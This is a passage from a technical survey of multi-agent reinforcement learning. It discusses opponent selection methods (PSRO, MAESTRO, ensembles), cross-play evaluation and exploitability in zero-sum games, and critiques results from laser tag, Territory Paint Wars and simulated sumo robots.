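They also tested PSRO and DCH in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting, where they could calculate exploitability. This is impossible in laser tag. Compared with neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and DCH approached equilibrium faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up harder to exploit. However, PSRO and DCH won more against fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues think the two methods give up some precision in exchange for agents that can adapt to a range of opponents. An agent can therefore do well against most players and still have weaknesses that a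 dedicated opponent could find.

### Varying the map as well as the opponent

DCH agents trained and played on one map at a time. *MAESTRO* (2023) studies agents that face unfamiliar maps as well as unfamiliar opponents. In its zero-sum version of laser tag, each episode ends with the first tag, and neither agent gets a reward if time runs out before then.

The training method, also called MAESTRO, trains a single agent, the student. It periodically stores a frozen copy of the student as a future opponent. It also generates random square maps, from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 cells, with walls in up to half the cells. For each frozen opponent, it keeps a list of the maps on which the student has the highest regret against that opponent. Regret is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn and what the student earns. The best possible policy is unknown, so in laser tag the method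 estimates regret as the highest return the student has achieved on a map minus its current predicted return.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) explains why regret is a better guide than difficulty. Regret is high only where the student could do better. It is low on easy maps, where the student already does about as well as anyone could, and on impossible maps, such as one where a wall separates the two agents, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

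The method chooses the map and the opponent as a pair. *MAESTRO* illustrates why with an example of three opponents, A, B and C, and four maps. Averaged over the maps, the student has the most regret against opponent C. Averaged over the opponents, it has the most regret on map 3. But its regret is 0.4 against C on map 3 and 0.6 against A on map 1. A method that picked the opponent and the map separately would choose C and map 3, and miss the pair from which the student has most to learn.

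Like PSRO, MAESTRO gives every opponent a minimum probability of being chosen. With five stored opponents and the setting used in the experiments, the opponent with the highest regret would get 92 percent of the episodes and the other four would get 2 percent each.

The researchers compared the method with six others, which combine two ways of choosing maps with three ways of choosing opponents. The maps were either random or selected for high regret without considering the opponent. The opponents came from one of these schemes:

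- self-play against the agent's current copy
- fictitious self-play against all past copies equally often
- prioritized fictitious self-play, which favours the past copies that the agent beats least often

Each method produced ten agents that differed only in their random seed, and each agent took about a week to train on one GPU. The test used 13 human-designed maps that no agent had seen. For every pair of methods, each of the ten agents from one played each of the ten from the other for five episodes on each map, a total of 10 × 10 × 5 × 13 = 6,500 episodes.

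Self-play agents led early in training, which the researchers attribute to more frequent updates. By the end, MAESTRO agents had the highest average return in the round robin. The paper plots these returns but doesn't list the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the lead. Two reduced versions of MAESTRO also did worse than the full one. One drew its past opponents at random, and the other favoured those the student found hardest to beat. A variety of past opponents was evidently not enough to match the full method.

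MAESTRO agents also played specialists on four maps. Each specialist had trained only on the map being played, for the same number of updates as the MAESTRO agents, which had never seen it. The MAESTRO agents won on average. Experience with many different situations and opponents apparently helped more than knowing the map, and the researchers present the result as progress against overfitting to co-players. But the specialists had trained on a single map as well as against a narrow range of opponents, so the result can't show how much of their weakness came from the opponents.

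These results don't measure a cross-play drop, because all the round-robin matches are between agents from different runs and there is no baseline result for an agent playing with its own training partner. MAESTRO agents could have won because they had co-adapted less, or because they were better at navigating mazes and shooting. The ranking can help someone choose a training method, but it doesn't show how much any of the seven kinds of agent had adapted to its own opponents.

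### The cost of training many responses

PSRO needs a new best response for every player in every round, each a full reinforcement-learning problem. As Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, DCH trains these responses in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce their number. Their paper lists the method from the 2006 coevolution paper, which Oliehoek also co-wrote, among the ancestors of PSRO.

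In ordinary PSRO, the episodes that train player 1's response can't be used to train player 2's. Bighashdel and colleagues instead let both players act according to their current meta-strategies, record the games once, and train both responses from the same recordings. In their Leduc poker test, with 100 rounds and 10,000 episodes per response, ordinary PSRO needs 2 million episodes and the shared version needs 1 million. The saving grows with the number of players, because the same recordings can train all of their responses.

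The simplest version kept up with PSRO in an even smaller poker game, but in Leduc it stopped improving while its players were still much easier to exploit than PSRO's. A best response often requires moves that the current policies never make, so the recordings don't show where those moves lead.

Bighashdel and colleagues got the best results by recording games in which each player sometimes used the response it was currently learning. This change brought the shared version close to PSRO's accuracy with half the episodes. Training the responses separately in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap and would bring the total to about 1.1 million episodes. The results are averages over only three seeds.

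They also prove a bound for two-player zero-sum games. If the players depart from their meta-strategies with probability δ during recording, and each finds a response within ε of the best one, the final strategies are within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. But the method worked best at δ = 0.5, where the bound is ε + R. No player can gain more than R by switching policies, so the bound is uninformative at this setting, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

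In three games with simulated moving agents, the improved version was again about as hard to exploit as PSRO, and both were harder to exploit than independent learners. Bighashdel and colleagues acknowledge that even the more efficient version needs many rounds and far more episodes than ordinary multi-agent training.

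## What cross-play can show in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, the players' combined return is always zero, so it can't fall as it did in laser tag. An agent can still do much worse against an unfamiliar opponent than against its training partner, but the opponent gains whatever the agent loses. The average of a cross-play table can therefore be useless as a measure of skill, but a single lopsided cell can prove that a policy is weak.

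### Why the average stays the same

Take a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, in which both players have the same moves and rewards, and suppose that each training run produces one policy that can play on either side. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe such a game as a function φ of two agents, v and w, which gives the result for the first one. It has the property

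φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

If agent v beats agent w by some margin, w loses to v by the same margin. Subtracting one half from the probability of winning gives win rates this property, with an even match counting as zero.

Because the game is zero-sum, the cell for run 1 against run 2 in a cross-play table cancels out the cell for run 2 against run 1. Every off-diagonal cell has a matching cell like this, so the off-diagonal average is zero. Each diagonal cell is a policy's result against itself, which must equal its own negative and so is also zero. The self-play and cross-play averages are therefore both zero for any set of agents.

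Here is an invented example with three runs. Each cell gives the row agent's win rate in percent, counting a draw as half a win.

| | Against run 1 | Against run 2 | Against run 3 | Mean against other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Run 2** | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| **Run 3** | 20 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The six off-diagonal cells average 50 percent, as they would for any three agents, however strong or weak. The individual rows are more useful because they show that run 1 produced the best of the three agents and run 3 the worst.

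Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the example, an agent's rating is the mean of the three cells in its row, minus 50, which gives 20, 0 and −20. By these ratings, run 1 should beat run 2 in 70 percent of games, run 2 should beat run 3 in 70 percent, and run 1 should beat run 3 in 90 percent. The actual figure is 80 percent for each pair. The 10-point differences form a small cycle that favours run 1 over run 2, run 2 over run 3, and run 3 over run 1.

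### Separate policies for each seat

Some training programmes produce a separate policy for each player, as in Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag experiments. Mirror cells then contain different pairs of policies, so their payoffs need not cancel. Player 1's average payoff can therefore be lower in cross-play than in self-play, but player 2's is then higher by the same amount.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. Suppose run A ends with player 1 always showing heads and player 2 always showing tails, while run B ends with the reverse. The table gives player 1's return.

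| | Player 2 from run A (tails) | Player 2 from run B (heads) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run A (heads)** | −1 | +1 |
| **Player 1 from run B (tails)** | +1 | −1 |

Player 2 wins every self-play game and loses every cross-play game, which is the largest drop the game allows. A researcher who looked only at player 1 would conclude that agents do better against opponents they didn't train with.

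The result also depends on when training stops. In run A, player 1 could start winning by switching to tails. Player 2 would then switch to heads, player 1 would follow, and the cycle would repeat. Both runs happened to stop just after player 2 had adapted. If each had run for one more switch, player 1 would have won every self-play game and lost every cross-play game. With many runs that stop at random points in the cycle, neither player would have an advantage in self-play or cross-play.

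Such cycles are a problem in training. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in small steps that increase its expected return. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that in simple self-play, these methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of settling on an equilibrium.

Playing each match twice, with the seats swapped, makes the wins and losses cancel again. Run A's player 1 beats run B's player 2, but run A's player 2 loses to run B's player 1, so the match between the two runs is a draw. A run's match against itself is always a draw for the same reason.

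### Why equilibria from different runs fit together

In the lever game, two runs can each find an optimal plan and still fail when they swap partners. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Let u(x, y) be player 1's expected return when player 1 uses policy x and player 2 uses policy y. Player 2 receives −u(x, y), so player 1 tries to maximize u and player 2 tries to minimize it.

Suppose one run reaches the equilibrium (x₁, y₁) and another reaches (x₂, y₂). *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) includes a short proof that all four combinations of these policies give the same return, and that the swapped pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are also equilibria. This property is called interchangeability.

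In the first equilibrium, player 1 can't gain by switching to x₂, and player 2 can't gain by switching to y₂:

u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂)

In the second equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to its policy from the first:

u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁)

Together, the two lines form a chain that begins and ends with u(x₂, y₁). Since the values in the chain never decrease, all four returns must be equal.

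We still need to show that x₁ and y₂ form an equilibrium. No policy earns player 1 more than u(x₂, y₂) against y₂, and x₁ already earns that much. No policy can hold player 1 below u(x₁, y₁) against x₁, and y₂ already holds player 1 to that amount, so neither player can gain by switching. The same argument works for x₂ and y₁.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same return, called the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of strategies has a value, provided that players may choose at random. Players in these games don't need to select the same equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) makes the same point about a related class of games.

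Swapping opponents between two runs that have both reached equilibria doesn't change the return. If the return does change, at least one run had not reached an equilibrium, and a clash between equally good conventions can't explain the change.

### How far a result can depart from the value

Training seldom reaches an exact equilibrium, but exploitability limits how far a result can be from the game's value. Call the value v. The exploitability of player 1's policy, e(x), is v minus player 1's return against a best response. The exploitability of player 2's policy, e(y), is the return that a best response earns player 1 against it, minus v. No opponent can do more damage than a best response, so every pair of policies satisfies

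v − e(x) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ v + e(y)

The left side limits how badly player 1 can do, and the right side does the same for player 2. The result therefore differs from the value by at most the exploitability of the policy that does worse than the value.

A result far from the game's value therefore proves that one of the policies has a weakness. If the value is an even result and a policy wins only 20 percent of its games against some opponent, its exploitability is at least 30 percentage points. The opponent's quality doesn't matter, because an equilibrium policy would have scored at least 50 percent against anyone. A result close to the value doesn't prove that a policy has no weakness, since another opponent might find one that this opponent missed.

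A policy's worst cross-play result is therefore better evidence of exploitability than its average. But the worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than it is, so a researcher should rerun that pairing before relying on the figure.

The bound also shows why a cross-play drop is hard to interpret. The drop is measured from an agent's self-play score, which may be high because its training partner is weak. In matching pennies, player 2's return falls by 2 points, from +1 to −1. The game's value is 0, which both players can guarantee by tossing a fair coin. One point of the drop therefore comes from the training partner's weakness, and the other from player 2's own weakness.

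In general, a player's drop can't exceed its own exploitability plus that of its training partner. Lanctot and colleagues call this sum NashConv and use it in their poker experiments to measure the distance from equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues report half the sum, which is how much a best response wins on average if it plays each seat half the time.

The right reference point for a result is the game's value, which isn't always even. Rudolph and colleagues calculated the values of several games in which a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks, the value is about 0.67 for the first player, so a second player that loses by this margin on average has shown no weakness. In a small hidden-information version of the board game Hex, the first player can always win, so the value is 1. The second player can't do worse than that, and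 any result below 1 reveals a weakness in the first player.

### Agents that share a weakness

Suppose three runs of rock-paper-scissors produce an agent that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each wins every game against one of the others and loses every game against the other, so its average cross-play score is zero, the same as in self-play. But the bound proves that all three are as exploitable as an agent can be, because each has a pairing it always loses.

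Now suppose all three runs settle on rock. Every game is a draw, so every cell in the table is zero. These agents are just as exploitable, because paper always beats them, but the table doesn't show it. A researcher who took small differences between runs as a sign of good training would prefer the programme that always produces rock.

Adding more runs helps only if some of them produce different opponents. If each run picked rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, three runs would all agree one time in nine, and ten runs would almost never all agree. But if something in the training programme leads every run to pick rock, even a thousand runs won't include one that plays paper.

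A table can also mislead when it leaves out some agents. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that rock and paper alone give a different impression from all three moves together. Paper looks simply better than rock until scissors is added. Similarly, an agent that loses to everyone in a sample may still beat an important opponent outside it.

For some games, researchers can avoid these problems by calculating exploitability exactly. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in less than two minutes for five games. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart), compared with 936 in Leduc poker. They then compared seven learning algorithms in about 7,000 training runs and found that general-purpose policy-gradient methods were usually the hardest to exploit.

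PSRO, the general procedure behind the laser-tag remedy, did poorly in most of the games. In the four board games, at least half of the PSRO settings produced an exploitability above 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. But the study tested only the original version of PSRO and stopped each run after 10 million steps. In the small Hex game, some settings reached an equilibrium with some seeds but not with others, so runs that differ only in their seed can differ greatly in quality.

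Rudolph and colleagues consider head-to-head results an unsatisfactory measure, partly because strategies can beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and partly because researchers use different opponents. In their experiments, though, head-to-head matches ranked the algorithms in broadly the same order as exploitability did. When a game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, studies such as *NashPG* (2025) estimate it by training an adversary, which can miss weaknesses if trained too briefly.

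### Where the argument fails

Interchangeability does not extend to games in which players can gain or lose together. *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
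| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one run converges on action 1 and another on action 2, both earn 2 in self-play, the highest possible reward. When they swap partners, each agent receives −2. Action 3, like the lever worth 0.9, is the safe choice with an unfamiliar partner.

The earlier proof doesn't apply here because both players receive the same return. In a zero-sum game, player 2 can't gain by switching, so a switch can't reduce player 1's return. In this game, a switch can reduce both players' returns. Equilibrium only guarantees that neither new pair earns more than 2, so a new pair can still earn −2.

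The exploitability argument also fails. A large drop doesn't prove that either policy is weak, because incompatible conventions can also cause it.

Zero-sum rewards aren't enough when there are more than two players. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, describe a game in which player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can attack either player 0 or each other. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out and player 0 can safely relax. Suppose that a successful attack wins 1 point from its target. This is then an equilibrium because if player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win a point but lose one to player 2.

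But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 while it relaxes, player 0 loses 2 points. Its policy was part of an equilibrium, and the rewards still add up to zero, but the policy doesn't protect player 0 when both opponents change their policies. MacQueen and Wright call the largest such loss the policy's vulnerability. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has a vulnerability of zero.

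### A collapse that self-play did not reveal

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, gives a recent example of how little a self-play win rate can show. Two agents, Pink and Green, move around a 10-by-10 grid and paint the tiles they step on. They can repaint each other's tiles, but an agent can use a step to lock the tile it is on so that its opponent can't repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins.

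The agents have separate neural networks and learn at the same time with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. In the first version of the programme, Pink won only 26.8 percent of games against an opponent that moved at random, because of errors in the rewards and other parts of the training. After Singh corrected these errors, Pink won 73.5 percent of games against the random opponent at episode 8,000. By episode 12,000, its win rate against the random opponent had fallen to 21.6 percent, while its win rate against Green during training had stayed near 50 percent.

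Singh attributes the fall to co-adaptation and calls it competitive overfitting. The steady self-play rate is unsurprising. Apart from the occasional draw, every win for Pink is a loss for Green, so the rate stays near 50 percent if both agents improve or deteriorate by similar amounts. Singh therefore recommends regular tests against a fixed opponent from outside the run.

The collapse comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often it would happen with other seeds. Singh's remedy, opponent mixing, replaces Green with the random policy in 20 percent of training episodes. Across ten seeds of this version, Pink won an average of 77.1 percent of games against the random opponent at episode 12,000, with individual runs ranging from 55.7 to 93.9 percent.

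All ten runs did far better than the one that collapsed. But with mixing, Pink meets the random policy in about 2,400 of its 12,000 training episodes, so the test opponent is no longer new to it. The improvement shows that Pink can learn to beat an opponent it trains against, which is a weaker result than the restored generalisation Singh describes.

Mixing alone also wasn't enough. Singh trained another version with mixing but without scaling the network's inputs to a common range. Pink won 97 to 100 percent of its recent training games by episode 8,400, but only 12.6 percent against the random opponent in the test at the end. Singh again attributes this to co-adaptation. However, if the training figure includes games against the random policy, Pink must have been winning most of those too. In that case, either it lost that skill in the remaining episodes or the test differed from training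 in some other way.

### Had Pink and Green reached an equilibrium?

Singh describes the collapse as ending in a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies. If only winning and losing count, this is wrong. The agents have the same moves and start in mirrored positions, so the value of the game is an even result. An equilibrium policy would score at least 50 percent against any opponent, including a random one, but Pink won 21.6 percent.

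Draws can't account for the difference. If a draw counts as half a win, about 57 percent of the test games would have to be draws to bring Pink's score up to 50 percent. Singh reports draws in fewer than 2 percent of episodes. At that rate, Pink's score is at least 27 percentage points below the game's value, so its exploitability is at least that high. One run is enough to reject the claim because the claim is about that particular pair.

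The training rewards are not zero-sum, although Singh describes the game that way. An agent receives 0.1 for each tile it gains, loses 0.1 for each tile it loses, and receives 0.5 for each new lock. At the end, it receives 1 for winning or −1 for losing. The final rewards cancel out, as do the rewards when one agent repaints the other's tile. But painting a neutral tile or locking a tile rewards one agent without immediately penalizing the other. Singh reports returns between 5 and 30 after correcting the rewards, whereas the two agents' returns would add up to zero in a zero-sum game.

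Winning instead of losing is worth 2 points, the same as four locks, so an agent could earn more by losing if that let it lock five more tiles. When Singh removed the reward for winning in one run with mixing, Pink still won 87.1 percent of games against the random opponent, compared with 93.9 percent for the same seed with the reward. Most of what Pink learned evidently came from the rewards for tiles and locks.

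Pink and Green could be in equilibrium in this general-sum training game even though Pink loses to a random opponent. But the study provides no evidence that they are, and an even win rate would not be enough to show it. To test for equilibrium, Singh would have to train a new Pink against the existing Green, and a new Green against the existing Pink, and see whether either could earn more than the agent it replaced.

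### What a random opponent can and cannot replace

Singh's test measures performance against a random opponent, not against agents from another training run, so the fall from 73.5 to 21.6 percent is not a cross-play drop. The ten runs with mixing could be used to test cross-play by pairing every Pink with every Green, which would give 100 pairings, 90 of them between agents from different runs.

Such a table might not have revealed the original collapse. If several runs without mixing had all settled on the same narrow way of playing, their agents might still have split their games evenly, like the three agents that always play rock. The random opponent exposed a weakness that agents from other runs could have shared.

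Good scores against a random opponent are much less informative, because a random opponent doesn't look for weaknesses. Even the agent that beat it in 93.9 percent of games might lose nearly every game to a competent Green from another run.

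## Sumo and penalty shootouts between simulated robots

Long before the tile-painting agents Pink and Green, OpenAI researchers reported a similar problem in simulated robots. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained robots to wrestle, race and take penalties against each other. After very long training, the robots did well against familiar kinds of opponent but not against others.

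### Four games and two bodies

The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a program that models the physics of jointed bodies. The ant has four legs and 8 powered joints, and the humanoid has two legs, two arms and 17 powered joints. Each policy receives data on its own body and the opponent's position and joint angles. The table shows the rewards in the four games.

| Game | Win and loss | Other rewards |
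|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | The first to reach the opposite side gets +1,000, the other −1,000 | If neither arrives, both get −1,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner that gets past the blocker gets +1,000, the blocker −1,000 | A runner that fails gets −1,000, and the blocker gets +1,000 if standing at the end or 0 if not |
| Sumo | An agent that knocks its opponent down or out of the ring gets +1,000, the other −1,000 | In a draw, both get −1,000 |
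| Kick and Defend | The kicker gets +1,000 for a goal and −1,000 for a miss, the defender the reverse | A successful defender gets +500 for touching the ball and +500 for still standing |

None of these games is strictly zero-sum. In sumo, a draw costs an agent as much as a defeat, so its expected reward depends only on how often it wins:

expected reward = 2,000 × probability of winning − 1,000

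The two agents' rewards add up to zero if one wins and to −2,000 if they draw. Both therefore benefit from avoiding draws, and an agent that is about to lose gains nothing by holding out for one. If agents trained separately drew more often than agents trained together, their total reward would fall, as it did in laser tag. The proof that equilibria from different runs are interchangeable doesn't strictly apply here either. But only one agent can win a bout, so their interests conflict much more than they align.

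### How much of the past to train against

A robot that can't yet walk almost never pushes an opponent out of a ring by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore start with a reward at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward, and gradually replace it with the reward for winning. The transition takes 500 iterations in most of the games. In each iteration, they collect 409,600 steps of experience and then update the networks with PPO.

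They also tried keeping the early reward throughout training. In Kick and Defend, the defender then learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker learned to carry the ball into the goal instead of kicking it. Normally trained defenders stopped this kicker easily. A drop can arise in a competitive game simply because an agent has a poor strategy and its training opponent is too weak to punish it.

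The choice of opponent also matters. When each ant in Run to Goal trained only against the latest version of its opponent, one ant became much better early on and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable. To find out how far back to go, Bansal and colleagues drew opponents from different stretches of the past:

opponent's iteration ~ Uniform(δv, v)

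Here v is the latest iteration, and δ is between 0 and 1. At iteration 1,000, δ = 1 gives only the latest opponent, δ = 0.8 gives versions from iterations 800 to 1,000, δ = 0.5 gives those from 500 to 1,000, and δ = 0 gives the full history. They trained sumo agents with each of these four settings and matched them against one another. The table shows the percentage of wins for the first agent, wins for the second, and draws. The paper lists only the wins, and the draws are the remainder.

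| First agent and second agent | Humanoid sumo | Ant sumo |
|---|---|---|
| Recent half v latest only | 59 – 13 – 28 | 36 – 35 – 29 |
| Recent half v recent fifth | 58 – 22 – 20 | 39 – 38 – 23 |
| Recent half v full history | 73 – 16 – 11 | 33 – 49 – 18 |
| Recent fifth v latest only | 46 – 26 – 28 | 36 – 37 – 27 |
| Recent fifth v full history | 52 – 36 – 12 | 33 – 49 – 18 |
| Full history v latest only | 55 – 37 – 8 | 51 – 29 – 20 |

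Among humanoids, the agent trained on the recent half of its opponent's history was clearly the best. It beat the agent trained on the latest opponent by 59 percent to 13, with 28 percent draws. Under the game's scoring, the first agent's average reward was +180 and the second's was −740. These sum to −560 rather than zero because draws are penalized.

Among ants, the agent trained on the full history won about half of its games against each of the others. Bansal and colleagues write that training against the latest opponent gave the worst performance. This is clear for humanoids, but the three ants trained on more recent opponents had nearly equal average win rates of 34, 36 and 36 percent.

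Each figure averages results from 30 points in training, 100 iterations apart, with 800 games at each point. This keeps the result from depending on when training stops, which was a problem in the matching pennies example. But the 30 points are successive stages of the same agents. The paper describes a contest between four agents for each body, which suggests one training run per setting. Some of the differences may therefore be due to the random seed rather than the choice of opponents.

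### The claim about other seeds

Training against old versions did not fully prevent overfitting, since these versions come from the same run. Bansal and colleagues report that after very long training, policies were still overfitted to their opponents' behaviour and did not generalize to other opponents, such as those "trained with a different random seed". They see a sign of this in the win rates, which oscillate during training as the agents adapt to each other's changes.

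Oscillating win rates suggest that agents are reacting to each other instead of steadily improving. But these games all take place within a single run, so they can't show how an agent would do against an opponent it hadn't trained with. An agent can also get worse while its win rate stays steady. Pink won about half its games against Green while losing the ability to beat a random opponent.

The paper includes no table of results between seeds. Its main evidence for the claim is indirect and comes from testing a remedy, an ensemble of policies that learn at the same time and initially differ only in their random weights. In each game, a policy plays against the current or a past version of a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. In a symmetric game such as sumo, that member can be the policy itself. PSRO also provides varied opponents, but it freezes them while each new policy learns.

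The test used sumo and followed the same steps for each body:

1. Train three policies together as an ensemble, and pick the one with the highest average training reward over the last 500 iterations.
2. Train three policies separately by self-play, and pick one in the same way.
3. Play the two chosen policies against each other for 800 games.

Bansal and colleagues plot win rates over the course of training but don't list the numbers. They report that the ensemble humanoid did significantly better than the self-play humanoid, while the ensemble and self-play ants performed about the same.

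*Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's post announcing the work, makes the claim more firmly. It says that policies were "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents" and failed against new ones, and that competing against a mixture of ensemble members and past versions dealt with the problem. The post doesn't mention that ants did not clearly benefit.

### Other reasons for the ensemble's win

The two humanoids had not trained against each other, so the result is a single cross-play match between two training methods. The ensemble humanoid may have won because it was less fitted to particular opponents, or because it was better at sumo.

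Bansal and colleagues suggest that ensemble training might have done better because a policy that trains alone can get stuck in a poor local optimum, where every small change makes it worse even though a very different way of playing would be better. They found ensembles less prone to this. A stuck policy is weak against any good opponent, including one from its own training run, so its losses wouldn't be evidence that agents play worse against opponents they didn't train with.

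The way the researchers picked the policies could also have favoured the ensemble. Its three members played one another, so their training rewards give some idea of which was strongest. The three separate policies never played one another. A policy playing its own current copy wins as often as it loses, so its average reward is −1,000 times the share of draws, however good it is. Against past versions, its reward is higher if it has improved a lot recently. Picking the highest reward may therefore have selected the strongest ensemble member, while among the separate policies it may have selected the one that drew least or had recently improved most, which is closer to a random choice.

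Playing all three separately trained humanoids against the chosen ensemble policy would help distinguish these explanations. If one or two had got stuck, those should lose badly and the rest should be competitive. If all three had overfitted to their opponents, they should all lose. Matches among the three would test the claim about seeds directly and need no further training. The researchers released their trained policies, which others later used to compile win rates between seeds.

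An agent that overfits to its opponents can still learn other skills. Bansal and colleagues took a humanoid trained in sumo, removed its opponent and exposed it to simulated gusts of wind. At the weakest setting, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. At the strongest setting, the figures were 123 and 95. The comparison somewhat favors the sumo humanoid, because the walker was moving when the wind hit. Still, the sumo humanoid had learned to keep its balance against forces that no opponent had produced in training.

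### Why humanoids and ants might differ

The ant and the humanoid gave different results in both sumo experiments, and Bansal and colleagues offer a different explanation for each experiment. For opponent sampling, they suggest that even a randomly moving ant is a good opponent in a small ring, whereas a randomly moving humanoid falls over within a few steps. A humanoid that trains against the full history therefore spends part of its time on opponents that fall over on their own. At iteration 3,000, a sixth of the full history dates from the first 500 iterations, when the reward for standing was still being phased out. Training on only the recent half of the history excludes these early opponents.

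For the ensemble, they suspect that ants from different runs behave too much alike. If three ants fight in much the same way, training an ant against the other two adds little to training it against itself. If so, an ant should also perform almost as well against an ant from another run, because it has already trained against similar behavior.

Both explanations fit the difference between the bodies. The four-legged ant is hard to topple and has fewer joints to control, so it may have fewer good ways to fight. A humanoid must balance on two legs, and a push at the wrong moment can end the bout. In one run, humanoids adopted a stable stance and learned to knock each other down with their heads. In another, one agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Stepping aside helps against an opponent that charges but not against one that stands its ground.

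However, Bansal and colleagues did not measure how much behaviour varied between runs for either body, and they mention seeing several different strategies in ants. The idea that ants behave similarly across runs is a plausible guess. A table of matches between seeds could test it, but evenly split results alone wouldn't prove it, since very different fighters can also be evenly matched.

### Policy ensembles in simpler games

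A few months earlier, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, had described the same problem and proposed a similar remedy. They warned that agents in competitive games can develop strong policies by overfitting to their competitors, and that these policies may fail when the competitors change strategy. Their agents move around a two-dimensional world and don't have to learn to balance.

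In this method, each agent has K separate sub-policies and picks one at random for each episode. Agents on the same side use matching sub-policies, so the variety comes from the opponents and not from teammates. The researchers compared ensembles with single policies in three games. They used K = 3 in the first two and K = 2 in the third:

- In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a target landmark, and an adversary that doesn't know which landmark is the target tries to push it away and occupy the spot.
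- In physical deception, two agents try to reach the target without revealing it to an adversary that is also looking for it.
- In predator-prey, four slow agents chase a faster adversary.

Lowe and colleagues list cooperative navigation as the second game in their text, but physical deception in their results table. The table is more likely to be right, because cooperative navigation has no competitors. The results below are averages over 1,000 trials. Higher numbers are better for the adversary in the first two games, and lower numbers are better for it in the third.

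| Game and measure | Both single | Ensemble adversary, single agents | Single adversary, ensemble agents | Both ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away, frames adversary holds target | 7.94 | 8.35 | 7.74 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception, frames adversary is at target | 4.25 | 5.55 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey, collisions | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.17 |

Ensembles did better than single policies in both roles in all three games, but the size of the benefit varied. Against single agents, an ensemble adversary spent 31 percent more time at the target in physical deception than a single adversary did, and the prey had 38 percent fewer collisions. The gain in keep-away was only 5 percent. Agents on the other side gained between 3 and 5 percent in every game when they faced a single adversary.

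The sub-policies must have become better individually, because an ensemble's unpredictability can't explain these gains. The opponents no longer learn during the test, and their networks have no memory they could use to identify the sub-policy they are facing. An ensemble's average score against them is therefore the average of its sub-policies' scores. This agrees with the laser-tag finding that most of the benefit comes from training against a mixture rather than from playing one.

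The better performance is hard to interpret because, as in the sumo test, the mixed pairings differ in training method as well as in whether the players trained together. To measure a cross-play drop, Lowe and colleagues would also have needed to test single agents from one run against a single adversary from another. They could have done this, since they trained their main models with at least three seeds per game.

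### A sumo comparison with hardly any winners

Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) also used ant sumo in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, but chose opponents differently. Their method trains a population of agents simultaneously and matches each learner with the current member that does best against it. They compared populations of four and eight agents with self-play against the latest opponent, the best past opponent or a random past one.

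The finished agents from all five methods played one another in RoboSumo, a sumo environment for simulated robots. Win rates for every pairing of methods fell between 48.4 and 51.6 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The population of eight narrowly beat each of the other methods, with win rates of 51.0 to 51.6 percent. In the same study's grid-world soccer game, win rates between methods ranged from about 16 to 84 percent.

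This contrasts with the 2017 result for ants, where training on older opponents gave an advantage. If draws count as half a win there too, the ant trained on the full history scored 61 percent against the ant trained on the latest opponent. That advantage was absent in RoboSumo, where agents trained on random past opponents scored 49 percent against those trained on the latest, with an uncertainty of about 1 point.

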